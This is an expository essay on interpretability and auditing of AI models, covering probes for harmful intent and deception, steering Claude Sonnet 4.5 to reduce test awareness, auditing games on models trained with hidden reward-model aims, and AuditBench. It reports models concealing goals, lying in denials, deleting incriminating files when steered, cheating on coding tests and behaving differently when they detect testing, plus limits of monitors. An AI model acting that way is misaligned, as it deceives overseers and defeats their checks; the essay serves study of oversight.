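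Much of what it found was already known. Republican members of Congress discuss illegal immigration, Democrats criticise tax breaks for the wealthy, and restaurant reviewers who mention food safety problems give low ratings. For the speeches and the headlines, though, Movva and colleagues report hypotheses that earlier detailed analyses had missed. A medical discovery would have to be more novel than that, because something missing from the published analyses may still be familiar to a newspaper editor. The hypotheses are also only correlations. Headlines that mention surprise get more clicks, but perhaps only because surprising stories are more interesting, in which case adding the word to a dull story won't help. An editor can find out in an afternoon by running two versions of a headline, whereas the Alzheimer's researchers have no test that quick.

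Peng and colleagues use this method as a leading example in arguing that SAEs are good for discovering things nobody has listed. The same five people wrote both papers, so the example isn't independent support for their argument.

Other researchers have since built on the method. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step so that researchers can hold background variables fixed. If one party gives more speeches about farming, for example, farming vocabulary will predict party without showing how the two parties differ when both talk about farming. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for verbal cues that text was written by AI and builds classifiers from them. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the answers of different chatbots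 and finds that Grok-4 asks users for more context far more often than GPT-5 does. It is hard to say whether this last result is knowledge extraction or a kind of audit, since it is a fact about a model.

These text studies all require less of a readout than the Pleiades study did. They use the embedding model as a measuring instrument, and their findings are about headlines, speeches or chatbot answers. Researchers don't need to know how the embedding model computes anything, or whether it uses the features itself, as long as the phrases make sense and hold up on new texts. This probably helps explain why the method produces dozens of findings.

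### What genomic models have yielded

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, is a large model of DNA from across all domains of life. According to Goodfire, which helped to interpret it, its internals contain recognisable features for the sequence, structure and function of DNA, and represent the tree of life as a smooth geometric surface. Biologists already knew the tree of life, so finding it in Evo 2 is a useful check on the interpretation method, which nobody would trust if it had missed it. Research on Evo 2 is now about where research on AlphaZero was once human chess concepts had been found in that model. It has shown that Evo 2 learned things people already know, but not yet what else it learned.

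Goodfire's project with Mayo Clinic comes closer to producing something new. Goodfire says that its interpretation of a genomic model predicts which genetic variants cause disease, with state-of-the-art accuracy on 839,000 variants from ClinVar, a public database. It also says it has published predictions for all 4.2 million variants in the database. Some of these predictions may be correct for variants that nobody had understood. But each prediction covers only one variant, and a geneticist who wanted a general principle would have to look for it among the features behind the predictions. The accuracy claim comes from the company's own summary, and Goodfire's press release discloses that Mayo Clinic has a financial interest in the technology.

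### Getting the knowledge from outputs instead

People can also learn from a model by reading what it writes. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI cautions that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

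No other extraction project in science has produced nearly as much. But mathematics is unusually well suited to extracting knowledge from a model's outputs, because a proof contains everything a reader needs to judge it. The reader doesn't need to know how the model found the argument or what its activations represented. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a mathematician must still judge whether that statement matches the manuscript's claim and whether the result is new or interesting. Someone must also check the reasoning in the manuscripts without formal proofs. Reading by specialists was also most of the work in sorting through SAE features.

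In the empirical sciences, a model's output establishes much less. If a language model suggested in plain English that fragment length is a marker of Alzheimer's disease, the suggestion would need the same cohorts and experiments as one from an autoencoder. The choice between the two methods then depends on which produces better suggestions for less money.

Movva and colleagues compared reading the features of an embedding model with baselines that included showing a language model a set of example texts and asking it for hypotheses. Reading the features worked considerably better. The researchers attribute the difference to the language models, which could take in only a few examples at a time and reasoned imperfectly about them. Both limits have eased a lot since early 2025, so the margin may be quite different with current models.

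The case for reading internals is stronger when a model does not produce language. Pleiades outputs predictions about DNA and, with the network on top, about patients, but none of these outputs will ever refer to fragment length. Goodfire claims more generally that internals yield findings that "do not surface from outputs alone". For a model like Pleiades, this is plausible but not quite proved, because researchers can also test the model through its inputs, for example by altering the fragment lengths in samples and checking whether the prediction changes. However, they can't easily vary a property they haven't thought of, and the SAE helps by supplying a list of properties to consider.

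A fair test of whether looking inside a model helps would give a second team the same model and data but no access to the internals, and compare what the two teams found. The Alzheimer's study had no second team. The advantage of access to the internals may shrink, because a capable AI agent could try thousands of changes to the inputs, more than any human team would have the patience for.

Some knowledge may be impossible to get from a model's outputs, even when the model can use language. A language model might predict something well without being able to explain what the prediction is based on, much as a strong chess player can recognise a good move but struggle to explain it. Or it might give an explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Such an explanation does limited harm to extraction, for the same reason that an unreliable feature does, but far more harm to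 an audit, because the auditor often wants to know how the model reached its answer.

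## When is it enough to look for one known warning sign?

Some audits don't require explaining how a model reached its answer. A company that runs a chatbot may only want to know whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack, or whether the chatbot has just contradicted something it had good evidence for. If the company can collect examples of the warning sign, it can train a probe to score every conversation for it. The case that auditing is easier than extraction is strongest here, because the auditor doesn't need most of what the grandmasters and the Alzheimer's researchers needed from a readout.

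### How to build a probe

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, trained a probe to detect harmful intent, meaning that a user asks a chatbot for something dangerous, whether or not the chatbot complies. They used 4,046 labelled training examples. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a collection for testing whether chatbots refuse, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (wording that tends to get round a chatbot's refusals) to some harmful requests. They made others innocent by adding an instruction, such as to count the words in the request.

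They then ran the prompts through Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's smaller language models, and recorded the activations at layer 20. The model has a separate list of activations for each token (a word or piece of a word), so the researchers had to choose which to use. Using only the activations at the token that ends the user's message worked about as well as taking the maximum over the whole prompt.

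A linear probe turns a list of activations x into a probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

and training chooses the weights w and the offset b to minimise

−Σ [ℓ log p + (1 − ℓ) log(1 − p)],

where ℓ is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one. A confident wrong answer adds a lot to this sum, and a confident right answer adds almost nothing.

Someone must also choose a threshold, the probability above which the probe raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more innocent ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of the rates of missed harmful requests and false alarms on examples kept out of training. They gave false alarms more weight because an attacker's request can look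 much like a security engineer's.

Finally, the probe has to work on data unlike its training data. Smith and colleagues tested theirs on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions that weren't in the training data, and it was still nearly perfect. It might have done worse if they hadn't found a flaw in their first version of the training data. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks, much as the blood-test network could score well by recognising a hospital. They noticed this because one of the SAE features that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks.

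Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. This can happen if a probe averages w·x over all the tokens. Suppose ten tokens describing an attack score 5 each and the rest score 0. The average is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens, but 0.005 in a prompt of 10,000. Using the highest token score instead avoids this dilution, and the researchers designed new probes along these lines. The probes also needed varied training data. The best ones did about as well as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro to classify each prompt. They cost less than a ten-thousandth as much, because they read activations the model has already computed. Google now runs such probes on Gemini, but they do little to stop a determined attacker who keeps rewording a request until it gets through.

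### Why so little of the network is enough

A linear probe measures a single direction in the activations, so the auditor doesn't need a complete list of features. She should also have little trouble understanding the result, because she wrote the label and already knows what a high score is supposed to mean. The warning sign doesn't have to be new to anyone either.

A probe can be useful for monitoring without being faithful. It can track something that only correlates with harmful intent, as long as the correlation holds wherever the company uses the probe. Smith and colleagues say they don't know whether Gemma has a single concept of harmful intent or their probe picks up a mixture of several, but the probe works in either case. To find out whether a network uses the hospital's identity, an auditor does have to intervene, but only on one direction.

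### Error rates for deception

Deception is harder to detect, because the same sentence can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested linear probes on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters that argued for true or false answers. Accuracy was no better than chance on the smallest models, 70–80% on those above 7 billion, and over 90% on versions trained to reason before answering.

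A year later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach on a much larger scale in *Telling FIBS*. They looked for statements that the model believes to be false, which avoided arguments about intent. Beliefs are hard to establish, so most of their 163,016 training transcripts use a simple case in which the assistant contradicts something the conversation has already made clear. The transcript alone then determines the label, and researchers can reuse the data on any model.

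The researchers tested the probes on AI agents working through long computer tasks. Some of the agents had been told to pursue a second, hidden task. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answer themselves, first "No" and then "Yes", and recorded the probe's score for each. Taking the difference between the scores cancels out anything in the transcript that would raise both. On a set of scenarios called SHADE-Arena, this gave an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest language model that read only the agent's actions. With false alarms held at 1%, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, caught a share of the sabotage steps at least 25 percentage points higher than Kimi K3, another large model, caught by reading the actions.

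The comparison slightly favors the probes. The researchers set each threshold on the same steps they then scored, though they did this for the language-model monitors too. Several leading commercial models did worse as monitors only because their providers blocked many of the requests. On a second set of scenarios with longer transcripts, the probes needed a more specific question, about a hidden side task, to avoid false alarms, so it helped to know roughly what the agent might be doing.

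Another experiment is closer to what an auditor would want. It used eight models, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Probes had to separate these false denials from true denials of goals the models didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, just over 0.8 for two, and 0.63 for one. A method that didn't use activations did about as well. It compared the probabilities that the model assigned to admitting and denying that it had lied, and its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probes.

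One of the eight models recommended a fictional cloud company, but only to enterprise customers. When its instructions identified the user as an enterprise customer, the probe detected 94% of the false denials, with 2% false alarms. When they identified the user as being on the free tier, it detected 2%, no better than random flagging. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free users, and that this persona in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal. If so, the denials to free users weren't lies, and the probe was correct not to flag them. But an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have cleared it without discovering how it treats enterprise customers.

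Much of the variation between studies seems to come from the training data. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that deception probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on clean benchmarks were fragile when the text's style changed. Adding varied styles to the training data brought the average AUROC back to about 0.98 on styles that were not in that data.

### Ten bad conversations in a million

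An AUROC near 1 can hide a detector that is awkward to use, because it averages over all thresholds and a company has to pick one. The probe for falsification in *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents under pressure, has an AUROC of 0.979. It catches 56.8% of the bad cases with the false-alarm rate set at 2%, and only 18.9% with the rate set at 1%. (This probe had a handicap, since it read the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed records of what Gemini had done.)

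Even 1% is a high rate of false alarms when the sign is rare. Suppose that 10 conversations in a million are bad, and that a probe catches 99% of them and flags 0.1% of the others. It will find 9.9 of the 10 and raise about 1,000 false alarms. In general, if a share π of conversations is bad, and the probe catches a share r of those and flags a share f of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is

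πr / (πr + (1 − π)f),

which is about 1% here. The table applies the same calculation to some measured rates. It is only a rough guide, since the researchers measured these rates on denials and on agents' actions, not on ordinary conversations.

| Detector | Bad cases caught | False-alarm rate | Found out of 10 | False alarms per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 99% | 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 |
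| Hollinsworth and colleagues, enterprise customers | 94% | 2% | 9.4 | 20,000 |
| *AgentDecept*, falsification | 56.8% | 2% | 5.7 | 20,000 |
| *AgentDecept*, stricter threshold | 18.9% | 1% | 1.9 | 10,000 |

The false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for half the alarms to be real. Confirming a rate that low would take about 300,000 harmless conversations without an alarm.

How bad this is depends on what happens after an alarm. If the company blocks the user automatically, it blocks about a hundred innocent people for each guilty one. But if an auditor wants to know whether the behaviour ever occurs, the hypothetical probe is very useful. She would have to read about 93 flagged conversations on average to find a bad one, compared with about 91,000 conversations chosen at random.

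A second check can also remove most of the false alarms. Kramár and colleagues accept the probe's result when its score is very high or very low, and pass the other cases to a language model. Using the language model on 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though the error bars are wide. In the invented example, a second check that cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones would leave 10 false alarms and 9.4 real ones. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but both could wrongly flag a conversation about defending a network.

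### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 tests

Probes only read activations. An auditor with one definite suspicion can also change them, as a case from 2025 shows. Anthropic had a set of 100 "honeypot" prompts, each giving a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself while nobody is logging its actions. Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved on about 11% of them, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on none.

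This was less reassuring than it sounds, because over 80% of Sonnet 4.5's answers included a remark that the situation looked like a test. Researchers could therefore no longer tell from the prompts how the model would behave if it thought the situation was real. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes how the company's researchers used steering to try to find out.

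The researchers collected 14 directions that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, and the second described it as having a conversation with a user. Subtracting the activations for the second from those for the first gives a direction that should correspond to testing. They then ran the honeypot prompts again, subtracting one of the 14 directions at every token.

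Subtracting any of the directions made the model mention testing less often. Some also brought back misbehaviour, at rates of up to 8–9%, though most gave between 0 and 5%. In one scenario, the model originally refused to destroy incriminating files and didn't mention a test. With the testing direction subtracted, it did its routine work and then deleted them. So the model may have been recognising tests even when it didn't say so.

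As a control, the researchers subtracted ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same strength as the others, and the model never misbehaved. A strong disturbance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the bad behavior, but the control doesn't show what the directions represent. Anthropic acknowledges that they might combine awareness of testing with something related to ethics, or that steering may have degraded the model's reasoning somewhat.

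The figure of roughly 8% is also the highest of 14 results. Even without that selection, a result of 8% on 100 prompts is compatible with an underlying rate from about 4% to 15%. The figure comes from an altered model in contrived situations, so it isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. Steering had a smaller effect on other tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, it raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4 without steering. In a test involving financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero. Anthropic concludes that the good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests and that the new model had also improved, which seems fair.

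The audit needed very little understanding of the model. The researchers got a usable direction from a pair of one-sentence prompts, without working out how Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test or what else it represents. But they knew to look for test recognition because the model's outputs kept mentioning being tested.

### Acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones

Peng and colleagues distinguish discovering unknown concepts from acting on known ones. Finding out what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem is an example of the former, and making a chatbot less sycophantic is an example of the latter. Targeted audits also deal with known concepts, and SAEs have mostly performed disappointingly on such tasks.

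Peng and colleagues rely on two large evaluations from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they trained one classifier on a model's activations and another on the SAE's version of them. The SAE classifiers had no advantage, even when examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. Wu and colleagues tested how well different methods detect 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including a linear probe and asking a language model, did better than the SAE. Prompting and retraining also worked better than SAEs for making a model include a given concept in its answers.

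Two facts make these results less surprising. An SAE's reconstruction is incomplete, so a classifier that works from it starts with less information. Developers also train chatbots to follow instructions, so asking one to mention a bridge is likely to work.

Smith and colleagues had expected SAEs to do better on new kinds of data, because they thought a probe restricted to a handful of meaningful features would be less likely to pick up chance patterns in the training set. But in the test on harmful intent, restricted probes with five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar data and did worse than the ordinary linear probe on new jailbreaks. Together with the other negative results, this led the team to give SAE research a lower priority. They still recommended SAEs for investigating puzzling behaviour, which is how they had found the question marks.

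Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment didn't test what people had hoped SAEs would do. Even if an SAE broke a model's activations into understandable features with nothing missing, a probe on a few of those features might not carry over to new data any better than an ordinary probe. He also argued that an ordinary probe hardly counts as interpretability if people only use it to classify, so when it does better, interpretability as a whole, and not just SAEs, may matter less for the task. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the decision was based on several failures, and that a tool with practical aims ought to help with a practical task like detecting harmful intent.

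Marks's objection to the experiment seems right, but it doesn't weaken the case that targeted audits are easy. If a classifier that explains nothing is enough for such an audit, the auditor needs even less from interpretability than its advocates supposed.

The result on steering has since become less clear-cut. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that Wu and colleagues had chosen the wrong features because they relied on a language model's guesses about what each feature meant. They instead measured how often each feature was active in texts with known labels, and gave each feature the label it matched best. Features chosen this way steered a model almost as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of retraining, though still not as well as prompting. This partly restores the case for SAEs, but the method needed labelled data, so the researchers again had to supply the concept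 themselves.

### When nobody has thought of the sign

A probe for the hospital's identity won't detect a shortcut based on the brand of test tube. An auditor could train a probe for everything she can think of, since each one takes little compute, but every added probe increases the false alarms. If 100 probes each flag 0.1% of harmless conversations, and do so independently, together they flag 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The probes would also still cover only the warning signs that somebody had thought of.

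Knowing which sign to look for may not be enough either, because a probe also needs examples that isolate it. Marks describes a model whose answers might reflect either what it believes or what people already believe. Both kinds of model give the same answer when people are right, and the examples that would separate them are ones where people can't easily tell that they are wrong. He thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in problems like this, where the auditor can name the sign but can't collect clean data on it, and attributes only about 35% to finding problems nobody had anticipated. Another commenter doubted that such cases would arise often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. That doubt is reasonable for cyberattacks, where security engineers can write thousands of convincing examples. It is less persuasive for deception by a model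 that knows more than its examiners, or for a model that conceals the sign.

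## How well do audits find problems nobody has specified?

An open-ended audit is a search for something unknown, like the search for new biomarkers. A list of features from the blood-test network might include one that responds to raised potassium, but the auditor would still have to work out that a slow courier caused the rise.

Researchers can use Olah's auditing game to measure how often such searches succeed. Teams at and around Anthropic ran the game on language models in 2025 and again, on a much larger scale, in 2026. The two results give quite different impressions of how much interpretability helps.

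### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. (Olah and Hubinger were co-authors.) The aim concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it partly by rewarding high-scoring ones. A reward model imitates human judgement imperfectly, so a chatbot might learn to pursue high scores even when it has learned that users wouldn't want the result.

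The researchers invented 52 quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They trained the chatbot on fake news articles, paper abstracts and company memos that presented these quirks as real, many of them citing an Oxford study that doesn't exist. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of the quirks. It also exploited the other five, as well as new ones described only in a news article in its prompt. This was good evidence that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models rather than 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it not to admit any of this when questioned.

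The four teams knew only that the model might behave in concerning ways. They had up to three days to explain one odd behaviour, the model's habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and to list other behaviours with the same cause. To win, a team had to trace the habit to the reward-model quirks and name more than 90% of them. Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data, including 4.5 million pieces of text, about 450 of which were the fake documents.

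| Team | Access | Route to the hidden aim | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | Found a revealing SAE feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | Catalogued odd behaviour, then found a revealing feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, data, no SAEs | Got the model to leak keywords, then searched the data | 10 |
| 4 | Chat only | Never found it | 70+ |

One member of Team 1 solved the game in 90 minutes. He or she gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the features that were most active at the full stop. After almost 200 of them came one whose strongest examples in the training data were the fake documents. Team 3 wrote the beginning of the model's answers for it, in the form of a private note that broke off after "I should remember not to mention". Some of the completed notes mentioned reward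 models and the Oxford study. (Team 3 actually reached the documents slightly earlier by searching for an invented person's name, which happened to recur in them, but it was about to search for the better clues.)

The teams also wasted a good deal of time because they didn't know what they were looking for. The model tended to insert atomic numbers and national populations into its answers because it had learned that reward models score such answers higher, and some auditors searched these numbers for coded messages.

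### How much the autoencoder contributed

The 90-minute win may be weaker evidence for interpretability than Marks and colleagues first thought. They later used Team 1's sentence as a query in an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to the query, and one of the fake documents came 20th. The search used only a small separate model, so it can't have extracted anything hidden in the audited model. The SAE feature might likewise have been matching a sentence about AI misbehaviour with documents about AI misbehaviour.

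The autoencoder did have an advantage when the researchers started from examples of the behaviour. Searching with a recipe that included out-of-place chocolate usually failed to find the fake documents, but features about reward-model quirks were active when the model processed such examples. The researchers also looked at the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a conversation. Only 83 of the autoencoder's million features were active on more than 90% of these markers, and two of the 83 concerned reward-model quirks. An auditor could read 83 features in an afternoon, but the researchers already knew the answer and thought of checking that marker only after noticing one of the features there.

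Access to the training data seems to have mattered more than access to the internals. All three teams with the data won, including the one that used the model only through its inputs and outputs. Team 4, which lacked the data, noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10, but identified fewer than 15% of the quirks. It could have won by asking about the Oxford study by name, since the model then describes the study in detail, but it was hard to think of that question.

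This was only one game, with teams of different sizes and backgrounds, and the planted flaw was unusual because the training data included hundreds of written descriptions of it. A flaw that emerges from many small influences in training would leave no such documents for auditors to find through a feature or a search. Marks and colleagues concluded that interpretability can help an audit in principle and that they would need more blind games to know whether it does in practice.

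### Agents that can play more than once

A human team can play the game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers gave the same challenge to an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, and the last two were both key to winning. It won 13% of the time under realistic conditions, often failing because it fixed on an early idea. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. The researchers developed and tested the agent on the same game, so these rates may be somewhat inflated.

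They also built an agent that doesn't use a model's internals. It holds hundreds of conversations with the model at once and picks out the strange ones for a person to review. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours in test models. Anthropic used the agent before releasing Claude Opus 4 and found several behaviours that the company later described in that model's system card.

### AuditBench

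Testing tools on one planted flaw can't show which of them work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to have hidden behaviours. The 14 behaviours include flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally.

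Each behaviour appears in four models because the researchers varied two parts of the training. They implanted the behaviour with either 40,000 documents describing it or 3,000 conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the model not to confess to the behaviour. The milder method trained it to imitate answers without a confession, and the stricter one also penalised answers that contained one.

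The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the target's hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them captured it. Each target was audited 16 times in each of 13 set-ups, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

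The tools fell into two groups. Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs. In prefilling, for example, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, as Team 3 did. In user sampling, the model writes the user's message instead of the assistant's, and in text completion, it continues raw text outside any conversation. The researchers also built a version of each tool in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at once and the agent receives all the results.

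White-box tools use the model's internals. The agent could get a list of active SAE features, or steer the model towards honesty or confessing. It could also use an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, or a logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into words as if that layer were the last.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate over all models |
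|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Ready-made conversations testing for sabotage and similar | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped mainly on easy targets. Among models given the milder secrecy training, the tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those that had learned their behaviour from documents, but made hardly any difference on those that had learned it from conversations. Among models given the stricter secrecy training, the tools lowered the success rate slightly, by 3.5 percentage points on those taught by documents and 3.8 on those taught by conversations.

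These changes nearly cancel out, so adding a white-box tool made almost no difference on average. That average includes steering towards honesty, which by itself lowered the agent's score by 13 points. The other four white-box tools must have raised the score by about 3 points on average, compared with 16 to 22 points for the tools with varied prompts.

The varied prompts also had limits. They worked best on models trained on documents, where text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time. This is apparently because a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own strange behaviour will write similar text when asked to continue a document. On the hardest group, trained on conversations and given the stricter secrecy training, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

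### Evidence the agent couldn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by checking whether the tools' outputs contained useful evidence about the hidden behaviour. Several tools that did well on this test didn't help the agent, for reasons that have more to do with investigating than with interpretability.

The agent never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The helper model did the job that the agent didn't do itself.

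Other tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. An agent that had read the ready-made conversations sent the target about a third as many questions as an agent without them. It found one behaviour, a tendency to defer to mistaken users, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But on another, an excessive concern for animals, its score fell from 60 to 37.

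The agent also overlooked evidence it already had. One model cheats on programming problems by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. The SAE's output included features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. An Alzheimer's researcher who sees "fragment length" on a list of features faces a similar problem, because it is easier to check whether evidence fits a hypothesis than to think of the hypothesis.

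SAEs did sometimes help. One model criticises AI regulation when a user mentions particular legislation. In the easiest version of this model, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, some of which concerned AI governance. But it succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with prefilling and varied prompts.

### Why interpretability looked better in 2025

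Team 1 could have won with the semantic search instead of the autoencoder, which resolves part of the disagreement. The rest probably comes from differences in what the auditors had to work with.

In 2025 the researchers trained their autoencoders on data that included the fake documents, so a feature about reward-model quirks could exist. The auditors interpreted each feature by reading the training texts that activated it, and for this feature those texts gave them the explanation. The AuditBench agent had no training data to read. Its autoencoder may also have had no feature for what the new training added, because Goodfire had trained it for the original Llama model, before anybody implanted the behaviours.

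Team 1 also chose its own prompt. The agent could use its SAE, logit lens and activation oracle only on the same 50 general prompts, which is a serious limitation when a behaviour depends on context. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find the model that praises Anthropic researchers, presumably because that behaviour is unlikely to appear in the activations unless such a researcher is in the conversation. User sampling with varied prompts found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the milder secrecy training, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic and the agent followed this lead. A white-box tool that read activations during the agent's own conversations might have done much better.

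The agent was also less skilled than the people who built the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect how a tool is packaged to matter less as agents improve, and models considerably stronger than Haiku 4.5 are now available.

Still, AuditBench favoured white-box tools in some ways. The researchers had trained the models to resist awkward questions and prefilling, which are black-box attacks, but not to resist having their activations read. Implanting one narrow behaviour also tends to leave traces in the activations that are easier to read than those of a behaviour that develops gradually. The black-box tools did better anyway, which counts against the white-box tools of early 2026, at least as packaged for an agent, but is weak evidence about tools that nobody had built yet.

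### Descriptions of activations in English

A list of feature labels is awkward to reason from, especially for an agent that has to guess which labels matter. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the list with ordinary sentences.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser V takes the activations h at one token and writes a description d. The reconstructor R reads only the description and tries to recover the activations:

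d = V(h), and then ĥ = R(d).

The reconstructor reads the description d inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear formula converts the reconstructor's activations at the last token into the estimate ĥ. Nobody has a correct description to train the verbaliser on, so its reward is the accuracy of the reconstruction, −‖h − ĥ‖². *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an independent version built on the small open model Qwen3-8B. In this version, the verbaliser writes eight descriptions of each list of activations, and training makes it more likely to produce the ones that led to better reconstructions. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to reconstruct the activations more accurately from the descriptions.

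The two models could develop a private code, since the reward doesn't require d to be true or even to make sense. In practice the descriptions read like plausible interpretations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that they grow more informative over training. They may stay readable partly because of how training begins. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), training was unstable when both models started as plain copies of the target model, so the developers first trained them on activations paired with Claude-written summaries of the text leading up to each one.

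This start also makes it easier for the verbaliser to invent details. Suppose the hidden-aim model from the auditing game is writing an omelette recipe, and the verbaliser produces "a recipe by a French chef, about to add chocolate to please a grader". If the words about chocolate and graders improve the reconstruction, training will favour them, which is what an auditor wants. If the reconstructor has learned to ignore the French chef, that detail doesn't lower the score, and it may stay in the description although nothing in the activations corresponds to it. The score applies to the whole description, so an auditor can't use it to tell which details to believe. She could delete a phrase and see whether the reconstruction gets worse, but even a phrase that helps may only be associated with what the activations represent.

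NLAs can reveal information that a model doesn't state when asked. One test in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* used English essays by writers with nine different native languages. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B to report hidden attributes such as the writer's native language, giving it either the text or an NLA's descriptions of four to eight randomly chosen activations from its own reading of the text. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried. This is encouraging for audits because a model may also represent a hidden aim without reporting it, but in this test the researchers knew which attribute to ask about.

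### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes a different way of getting words out of activations, called the Jacobian lens. It finds a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activations slightly along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token later.

The direction comes from derivatives. Let h be the activations at one position in an intermediate layer, and let J be the average, over many texts and over that and later positions, of the derivative of the final layer's activations with respect to h. The lens then computes

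s = U · norm(Jh),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and U is the matrix that it uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token. The highest scores in s give a list of words. Leaving J out gives the logit lens. That simpler tool is better suited to finding the next word than to finding something the model might mention in a few sentences' time.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, gives many examples of the lens showing words that appear nowhere in the text. When the model reads code with an unreported bug, the lens shows "ERROR". When it completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens shows "spider". Replacing the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6, so in this case the readout is faithful as well as comprehensible.

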